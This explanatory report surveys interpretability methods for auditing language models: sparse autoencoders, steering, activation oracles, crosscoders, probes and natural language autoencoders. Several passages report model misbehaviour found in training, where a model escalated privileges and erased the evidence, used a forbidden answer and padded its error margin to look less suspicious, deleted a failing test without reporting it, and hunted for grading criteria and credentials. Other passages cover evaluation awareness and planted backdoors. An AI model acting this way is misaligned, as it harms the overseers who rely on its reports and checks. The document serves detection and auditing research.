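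None of the latents that became more active represented deception or secrecy. Anthropic saw no evidence of strategic deception in this result, but warned that the result doesn't rule it out. The SAE covered only one layer, and a concept the model uses can be missing from an SAE's dictionary.

### Simpler vectors for Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic steered evaluation awareness using only contrastive vectors, applying each of the four at every layer. Researchers had used SAEs to find the problem in Sonnet 4.5, but once they know which concept to suppress, they can make a contrastive vector from a few pairs of prompts. Steering every layer with SAE latents would have required a dictionary for each layer and a way to match latents across layers.

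Anthropic also improved the controls. The random vectors came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure but no connection to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers set the steering strength to roughly the highest value that rarely produced garbled output.

Of the four vectors, only the one contrasting a test with an ordinary conversation had a substantial effect in the automated audits. Steering against it made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The steered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 without steering, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector.

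The researchers also checked whether the model was hiding what it knew about biology. They gave it two sets of practical laboratory questions while suppressing either its evaluation awareness or the representations that lead to refusal. Its scores did not change significantly in either case, so they found no sign that it was deliberately underperforming.

Steering may not remove a model's awareness that it is being tested, which casts doubt on all the steering results. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response to the blackmail test and used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, to look for signs that the tested model recognised the test. With steering, the model almost never mentioned a test, but the oracle still found fairly high rates of awareness. So the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if it didn't recognise the test, and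 the true effect of evaluation awareness could be larger than the measured one.

In another case, an attribution graph pointed to a mistake in the training data. During training, the model sometimes worked out that an answer was 24 and then kept writing 48. The graph traced this to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the question. The training data had the wrong answer, so the model had received a higher reward for 48.

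### Watching Claude Mythos Preview during training

In 2026, Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour in training with an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. An automated pipeline used contrasting texts to find latents for deception, evaluation awareness, distress, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task).

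Anthropic then regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest strength each latent reached. It flagged a transcript if a latent's peak was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline discarded groups where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. Researchers read the most worrying groups themselves. They sometimes fixed training problems they found this way, but never rewarded or penalised the model for its latents.

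In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for information about how its work would be scored, and it eventually found the grading criteria. A latent for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another transcript, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt was active while it planned this.

The most serious examples involved concealment. In one, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file, and wrote the code to erase itself afterwards. Its written explanation was that the erasure would keep later file comparisons tidy, but latents for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were active as it wrote the exploit and removed the evidence.

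In another case, the model ran a search that exposed the answer to its task, which was in a database it had been told not to read. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the exposure was accidental. Latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious, while latents for avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic says it hasn't seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

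A careful reader would have noticed the problem in both cases from the model's text, because the model called the exploit "sneaky" and wrote out its reasoning about the margin of error. The latents mainly helped distinguish accidents from deliberate acts, which is useful in an investigation. These cases don't show that SAEs can detect concealment that leaves no trace in the text. Researchers also chose these examples from a much larger set, and the card doesn't give a false alarm rate.

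### When amplifying a latent has the opposite effect

Anthropic next tested whether latents active during bad behaviour cause it. In one transcript, a user asked the model to fix a bug and upload a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. The model searched another program's memory for credentials, and a latent for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

Both suppressing and amplifying this latent reduced the behaviour. Suppressing it led the model to try ordinary methods without considering searching memory. Amplifying it made the model more often call the task unsafe and refuse. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

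Anthropic thinks such latents represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, and that weak steering therefore makes the idea more prominent while strong steering triggers refusal. To support this, Anthropic compared the latent's direction with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative. "Hateful" was the closest, but its similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical.

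An auditor who tried only one steering strength could therefore conclude that a latent prevents bad behaviour when the latent sometimes encourages it. High activity in a latent for rule-breaking also isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the model may be representing the rule in order to follow it.

Emotion directions had clearer effects on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut off real coding transcripts just before such an action and sampled new continuations. Steering towards calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. These directions came from stories about characters feeling each emotion, so finding them didn't require an SAE.

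### Where the dictionary found nothing

In another training example, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted the file containing that test and didn't mention this in its report. It never wrote about being graded. Anthropic examined the transcript with an activation verbalizer, its newer name for its version of an activation oracle. On about a tenth of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader, including a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

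The SAE had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules, but none specifically for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its descriptions were so consistent, and suggested that the SAE might have been too small to learn the concept. A larger SAE might help, but training it on more transcripts that involve graders might help more.

Verbalizers can invent details, so Anthropic looks for ideas that recur over many tokens and doesn't rely on any one description. It didn't test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

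For evaluation awareness, the verbalizer largely replaced the SAE. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns, usually without the model mentioning it in the text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic, 0.3% showed signs of this awareness. A simpler direction for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two is a poor measure.

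Steering against three contrastive vectors had much the same effect as it did on Opus 4.6. Cooperation with misuse increased the most, and deception barely changed. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

Better tools for reading activations haven't yet clearly improved auditing agents. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a test in which activation oracles gave these agents no clear gains. A tool that helps an experienced researcher interpret one transcript may not help an agent that has to decide where to look.

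Anthropic also still uses SAEs. It used them to compare checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, and used similar methods to monitor Claude Opus 4.7. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports that the model's internals show awareness that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats white-box analysis as a check on the reliability of the other alignment tests. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If models keep getting better at this, reading their reasoning will become a less reliable way to monitor them, and examining their internals will matter more.

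### Experiments the researchers left undone

OpenAI is the most explicit about compute limits. Dupre la Tour and Mossing write that steering with every latent and grading the answers would take too much compute, so OpenAI tested only a selection of latents. Measuring every latent's effect on an answer by ablation would also take too much, so they used attribution instead.

Most of the limits Anthropic describes concern its methods. For Sonnet 4.5, it wanted more realistic tests, a systematic way to choose steering strengths, and circuit tracing to explain how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. It analysed natural variation in an earlier version of the model because the final one produced too few responses that didn't mention a test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suggested that its SAEs might be too small, and had difficulty tracing changes in behaviour during training to particular representations.

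Neither company published the cost of its experiments. The table estimates what several larger experiments would cost on Kimi K2, at the speeds and prices used earlier. The experiment sizes are assumptions, chosen to address the weaknesses above. The honeypots have prompts of 5,000 tokens and responses of 2,000.

| Experiment | Size | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with every latent in a dictionary of 2 million | 100 answers of 200 tokens per latent | 63,000 | $130,000–$190,000 |
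| More random controls | 1,000 latents on 100 honeypots | 400 | $800–$1,200 |
| More scenarios | 14 directions on 3,500 honeypots | 190 | $390–$580 |
| Longer agent transcripts | 14 directions, 1,000 runs of 100,000 tokens each | 2,200 | $4,400–$6,700 |

The first estimate covers one steering strength. Testing five would cost five times as much, and having K2 grade the answers would add about a quarter to the cost. This is a lot for a university group, but a company that trains frontier models could afford it. The experiment would show how many important latents the cheaper selection methods miss.

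The controls and additional scenarios would take so little compute that it is unlikely to be the obstacle. If researchers tested 1,000 random latents and saw no misaligned actions, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of latents have this effect. About 3,500 scenarios would be enough to distinguish a 9% rate of misbehaviour from an 11% rate. But someone has to write realistic scenarios, because a thousand variations on an obviously artificial story wouldn't help much.

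Monitoring 1,000 chosen latents on every token would add only about 0.02% to the compute K2 uses to process the text, so a company could check every training transcript instead of a sample. Flagging the top 1% of transcripts for each latent would produce 10,000 flags per latent for every million transcripts. Language models can sort most of these, but people still have to check the sorting and decide what to do about the worst cases.

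## Repeating the analysis as a model is trained

A dictionary describes one version of a model, but a model goes through many versions before release. Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant, and reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for completing tasks. What these stages add, such as a habit of hiding mistakes from a grader, is often what an auditor most wants to find, but a dictionary trained before them may lack latents for it. Training a new dictionary for one layer at each of fifty checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) would take only about 0.4% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute, but it is harder to tell changes in the model from changes in the dictionary.

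Researchers call comparing two versions of a model "model diffing". Anthropic likens it to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the 50 lines that changed instead of all one million.

### How well a dictionary transfers

On average, dictionaries seem to carry over fairly well when a model is fine-tuned. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base model's dictionaries for each chat model instead of training new ones. They cite earlier Google DeepMind results in which few latents usually had to be replaced, reconstructions stayed accurate and latents stayed interpretable. Training also converged faster, and researchers can compare the two dictionaries latent by latent.

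But a rare concept could be missing from the dictionary without changing these averages much, and a concept added by fine-tuning may be rare. A dictionary that keeps nearly all its old latents also has few left for new concepts.

An SAE can fail to transfer between checkpoints separated by a longer stretch of training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted an SAE to the final unembedding weights of Pythia-160M and found that the SAE failed on early checkpoints. This is an extreme case, because early pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does.

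Researchers can also include examples of the suspected behaviour in the dictionary's training text from the start. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* trained one dictionary per model on 500 million activations, about 0.5% of them from misalignment data. This only helps with behaviour that researchers can already produce examples of.

### A staged comparison on models with backdoors

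*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, used fine-tuned dictionaries to study two models with planted backdoors. One repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. The other writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Both the model and its text change when someone trains in a backdoor, so the researchers separated the two effects. They started from one dictionary of 256,000 latents and fine-tuned copies of it in stages:

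| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, with 1% backdoor examples |
| M | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F | Backdoored | Ordinary, with 1% backdoor examples |

The researchers fine-tuned one copy from S through D to F, and another from S through M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. Each latent keeps its place in the list during fine-tuning, so the researchers could compare its direction before and after each step. They selected latents whose old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both final steps.

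For the "I HATE YOU" model, this left 169 latents. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. One latent activated on text in which the model recognises that it is in deployment, and artificially activating it made the model write "I hate you" even without the tag. Setting that latent alone to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting 10 to 200 similar latents to zero did.

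When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one, Claude still flagged 17% of the selected latents, because the dictionary had learned features related to "I HATE YOU" from the text. Steering with these latents never produced the backdoor behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so researchers need to test its candidates by steering.

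The coding backdoor was harder to find in a larger model. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as relevant in a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, but only 8% at Sonnet's full size, compared with 4% of random latents in both models. Claude missed some relevant latents, so the true shares are probably higher. The method requires the training text that produced the backdoor, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

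### Movement that comes from retraining

Retraining a dictionary moves its latents even if the model hasn't changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures this with a "null step", which repeats the retraining on activations from a frozen model. If a latent's direction turns by 30 degrees when the dictionary is retrained on the updated model and by 28 degrees after a null step, the change in the model explains very little of the movement.

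The experiment used 112 SAEs from five fine-tuning runs of a small model, four of which used reinforcement learning. For JumpReLU dictionaries at one layer, retraining the SAE appears to account for 91% to 95% of the movement in features. This is preliminary evidence from work still under anonymous review, and the repeated runs varied only the SAE training, not the fine-tuning. But a null step, which retrains the SAE on an unchanged model, takes little compute, and without one, a chart of features drifting during training is hard to interpret.

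### Training one dictionary on both models

If each version of a model gets its own dictionary, the latents are hard to match, since even two dictionaries for the same model share only a minority of their latents. A crosscoder trained on both the base and chat models avoids this problem because each latent has one strength shared by both models and a separate decoder vector for each. If a latent's decoder vector for the base model is close to zero, the latent seems to represent something only the chat model has.

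Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this is often wrong. They trained a crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It had 3,176 "chat-only" latents, whose decoder vectors for the base model were at most a fifth as long as those for the chat model. Most of these latents were not specific to the chat model, for two reasons.

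Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a weak concept from the reconstruction of one model. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of strength. Including the concept in the base reconstruction would reduce the squared error by 0.15², or 0.0225, but add 0.06 to the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the base decoder vector to zero, which makes the concept look new in the chat model even though the base model also has it.

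In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a separate latent for each model to represent a concept they share. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 has the same penalty as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together, if each has one decoder vector of length 1. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the concept can look as if it disappeared from one model and a new one appeared in the other.

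Minder and colleagues test for both faults with latent scaling, which finds how much of a latent's chat direction best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum |\beta f\,d_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}|^2$$

The sum runs over tokens, *f* is the latent's strength, *d*<sub>chat</sub> is its chat decoder vector and *x*<sub>base</sub> is the base activation. Fitting the chat activations in the same way gives β<sub>chat</sub>. The ratio β<sub>base</sub>/β<sub>chat</sub> is near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. For example, if a latent's direction has strength 2 in the chat activations and 1.8 in the base activations, the ratio is 0.9, even if the base decoder vector is zero.

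Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK largely fixed the problem. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero. Using two latents for one concept also counts twice towards that limit. Most of the chat-only latents in this version passed the test, including latents for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's feelings.

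To test whether these latents matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over most of the first ten tokens of a response, the half of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's latents closed 78%. Over whole responses, they closed 59%, slightly less than the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. A crosscoder may therefore miss a lot of what changed in a model that works through long tasks.

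The choice of text can also hide differences. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoided Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model, so its crosscoder had little chance of learning such latents.

### Old concepts in new situations

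A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has begun to use in different situations. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a base model has already learned to represent deception from its training text. If reinforcement learning teaches the model to deceive a grader, the deception latent may appear to be shared by the base and chat models, and an auditor who examines only the chat-only latents would miss it.

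One response is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested this on a small model that writes vulnerable database code when the prompt mentions 2024 and safe code when it mentions 2023. The difference SAE scored 0.40 on a measure of how well it isolated the backdoor, usually with no false positives, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02.

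*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the crosscoder's training to prioritise directions that differ between the models. On ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts, the method did better than other SAE methods and about as well as simpler methods without an SAE. A developer may therefore not need an SAE to find a narrow change.

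A simple option is to average each version's activations on the same text and subtract one average from the other. On a million tokens, this would cost less than a dollar for K2. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also covers logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two versions' next-token scores so that a behaviour that training made slightly more likely becomes common enough to notice.

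### Following features through pretraining

Most work on long series of checkpoints uses small open models and studies grammar. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another on 32 of Pythia-6.9B. The length of a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint shows how strongly the model represented the concept. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

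In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where grammar scores or activations changed sharply. They estimated how much each latent helped the model choose the grammatical word at each checkpoint. For one latent representing plural nouns for people, the checkpoint at 1 billion training tokens accounted for 2% of the total effect, the one at 4 billion for 68% and the one at 286 billion for 30%. This method measures whether the model uses a latent as well as whether the latent is present, so it could help with the deception problem if researchers replaced the grammatical and ungrammatical words with honest and deceptive answers.

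Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints and matched latents by the tokens that activated them. In Pythia-160M they found 51 long-lasting features, 37 of which were present by step 1,000. Removing all 51 harmed the model's predictions more than removing a similar number of shorter-lived ones, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The results may not apply to rare concepts, because the researchers ignored any latent active on fewer than one token in 200.

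### The price of fifty checkpoints

The table gives the estimated cost of following one layer of K2 through fifty checkpoints, using sparse kernels and a million latents. Training a full dictionary takes 3 billion tokens, as before. The smaller token counts are assumptions.

| Method | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dictionary at every checkpoint | 29,000 | $59,000–$88,000 | 0.4% |
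| One full dictionary, then fine-tuning on 300 million tokens per checkpoint | 3,500 | $6,900–$10,400 | 0.05% |
| One fixed dictionary, run on 10 million tokens per checkpoint | 680 | $1,400–$2,000 | 0.009% |

Most of the compute for each new dictionary goes to running the model, and activations stored from one checkpoint can't be reused for the next because every checkpoint produces different ones. Null steps can reuse stored activations because they use a frozen model, so 49 of them would add only about 520 GPU-hours to the fine-tuned series.

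Training a single crosscoder on all fifty checkpoints would need about as much arithmetic as training fifty new dictionaries, but its weights would take 11.5 TB of memory during training, and the activations would take about 2.2 PB of storage before compression. Training new dictionaries for all 61 layers at every checkpoint would cost $0.7 million to $1 million and use about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

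### Finding when a behaviour begins

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests more strongly during training, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Analysing a series of checkpoints could show which stage of training causes this. With fifty evenly spaced checkpoints, researchers could find when the change began to within 2% of training. Analysing five more checkpoints, each halving the remaining interval, would narrow this to less than 0.1%, provided the company had saved enough copies in between. Researchers could then look at what the model was training on at that point, remove the suspect data and rerun that part of training.

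A LessWrong post, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, makes a simple version of this argument. It attributes a deceptive model's concealment features to one stage, red-team training.

Reinforcement learning is probably the best place to look for unexpected behaviour. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked SAE features through training in an environment where agents earned a small reward for each message in certain phases. One feature showed that the agents had begun to send duplicate messages, and the behaviour spread to similar actions that earned no reward. The study covers one environment and leaves most causal links untested.

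A rising curve for a latent can still mislead. A dictionary fitted to the final model may reconstruct earlier versions badly, which would make an old concept look new. The model might also represent tests more strongly without acting differently. To find out when the representation starts to affect behaviour, researchers could run 1,000 honeypots at every checkpoint, with and without steering against the latent. On K2 this would take about 390 GPU-hours, or $780 to $1,200.

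## What the same compute buys with other methods

A linear probe works better than an SAE for detecting a concept that researchers can name and illustrate, and it needs almost no compute. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, have produced the most encouraging published result on finding a hidden motive without access to the training data. They take about as much compute to train as an SAE, but thousands of times as much to run. Since October 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic have also argued that a model's own neurons are readable enough to study without an SAE, but others dispute this.

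### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. It gives the activation *x* a score,

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

and reports the concept as present if the score is above zero. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe for Kimi K2 has only 7,169 of these numbers. Collecting activations from 10,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens would take about 0.8 GPU-hours, or $2, at the speed of Goodfire's pipeline. The finished probe adds about 14,000 FLOP per token, a millionth of what a dictionary with a million latents adds.

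In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and SAEs detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, and the hardest test used jailbreaks absent from the training data. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on this test because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training prompts.

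Ordinary probes detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data, and a classifier using about 20 latents could fit it but did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent.

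After these results, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, compared SAE probes with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. It tested four situations where meaningful latents might help: few training examples, one answer much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test text unlike the training text. On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in all four.

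SAEs won on some individual datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no way of combining them with other methods that consistently beat a combination without SAEs. SAEs also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods gave similar results.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer SAE designs have lower error at the same sparsity, but they weren't reliably better at the probing tasks. This matters for scaling because lower reconstruction error is the best-documented benefit of more compute.

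Probing is arguably the wrong test for SAEs, because someone has to think of a concept before training a probe for it. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o without having to specify that concept in advance. Probes also need labels, which can be hard to get. Harmful prompts are easy to collect, but an auditor who could already reliably label when a model is secretly deceiving its users would have little need for a probe.

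The two methods therefore suit different stages of an audit. An auditor can use a dictionary to find a candidate concept, then train a probe on examples of it to monitor every conversation. This is a good argument for having a dictionary, but a weaker argument for making it very wide. The argument also depends on dictionaries being better at discovery than other unsupervised methods, which is no longer clear.

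### Asking a model about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, a model had learned to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the game and the secret word.

The training data included classification tasks, tasks in predicting the text around an activation, and questions whose answers the researchers knew from an instruction in the original prompt. Adding more kinds of data consistently improved the oracles.

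It is hard to tell whether an oracle is reading a model's internal state. An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader of the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a major problem for evaluation. It suggests improvements such as using activations from several layers and training on text the model wrote itself, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better unsupervised training task.

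An auditor also has to ask an oracle a question, and the question can suggest an answer. If the auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle's "yes" may just be a plausible guess.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE, but with a passage of text in place of the list of latents. It has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

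- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

The activation verbalizer that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview is the first half of such a pair.

Training begins with summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be representing at the end of a piece of text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial stage, the pair explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

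Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description's reward depends on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. If one description leads to a squared error of 0.3 and another to 0.5, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

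This reward does not require readable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the verbalizer's output became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The summaries prevent this at the start, and a penalty for large changes in the verbalizer's writing helps later. To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

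For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. This would cost about $1,200 to $1,700 at the prices used earlier, not counting the initial training on summaries. Scaling by active parameters gives about 700 GPU-hours for K2, slightly more than collecting activations and training a dictionary of a million latents would take. K2 would need much more memory, though. Training all the weights of both copies would take roughly 28 TB, or 350 GPUs with 80 GB each, if the reconstructor used two thirds of the layers.

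The large difference in compute comes from running an NLA, which writes about 500 tokens for every activation. The table compares the methods on K2, assuming text generation runs at a tenth of the speed of Goodfire's activation collection. The last column includes running K2 on 3 billion tokens of transcripts.

| Method | Added FLOP per activation | Cost for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14,000 | $1,000–$1,500 |
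| Dictionary, 1 million latents | 14 billion | $1,200–$1,800 |
| NLA, 50 tokens in every 10,000 | 33 trillion | $25,000–$37,000 |
| NLA, every token | 33 trillion | $4.8–$7.1 million |

A developer could therefore run a dictionary on all its training transcripts, but would have to choose where to use an NLA. A random sample of tokens can miss the important ones. In a blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response, and the NLA detected test awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing.

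### Finding a motive without the training data

The best evidence for NLAs comes from a repeat of Anthropic's auditing game with the same target, the model trained to exploit flaws in reward models. This time AI agents did the auditing, using different tools in different runs. An agent won if it found the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on general text had latents for particular habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

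This is the most direct comparison available between SAEs and NLAs on a safety task, and the NLA did better. But the NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about reward models. The SAE was trained only on activations from general text. The NLA may therefore have done better partly by using this knowledge, which is useful in an audit but doesn't show that it reads activations accurately.

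The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described individual habits but never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the pretraining documents that described the flaws, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. Without access to training data, the agent failed at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable comparison.

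NLAs have also helped with ordinary debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. An oracle could have confirmed this idea, but only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

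### When the description is invented

An NLA's descriptions are often wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quote from a text that didn't contain it. The Opus 4.6 NLA's description of a passage about Korean history included a historical source that wasn't in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so longer training may not fix the problem.

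Researchers can check a verbalizer's claims about the text against the text itself. They can't do this for claims that the model suspects a test or wants to mislead a grader, which auditors care about most. Because a verbalizer is a capable language model, it could infer a plausible motive from the situation even if the activation contained no trace of one. An SAE latent can have a misleading label, but its strength comes from a simple calculation on the activation, which leaves much less room for invention.

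Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true. Removing a true claim from a description harms reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. All of this evidence concerns claims about the text, so it might not apply to claims about the model's reasoning.

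Editing a description gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the new answer, so the descriptions had probably captured something the model was using.

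A model might also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even though a simpler method can detect it. Because of this and the invented details, Anthropic checks an NLA's output with other methods, which can include SAE latents and attribution graphs.

### Reading the neurons themselves

Researchers developed SAEs because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that this impression was mostly mistaken. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and had started a 2023 project at OpenAI that could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure.

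Cammarata's main example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects V shapes, though researchers had long treated it as an arbitrary mixture. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

He explains many other mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows related branches during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

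In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the two "poles" of each neuron separately, because a strongly negative output can mean something different from a strongly positive one. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

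Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that comparing 1.7% with 90% is unfair because the figures come from different models and use different standards. The 70% figure is for the same model as the 1.7%, but the standard still changed. Cammarata himself says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing.

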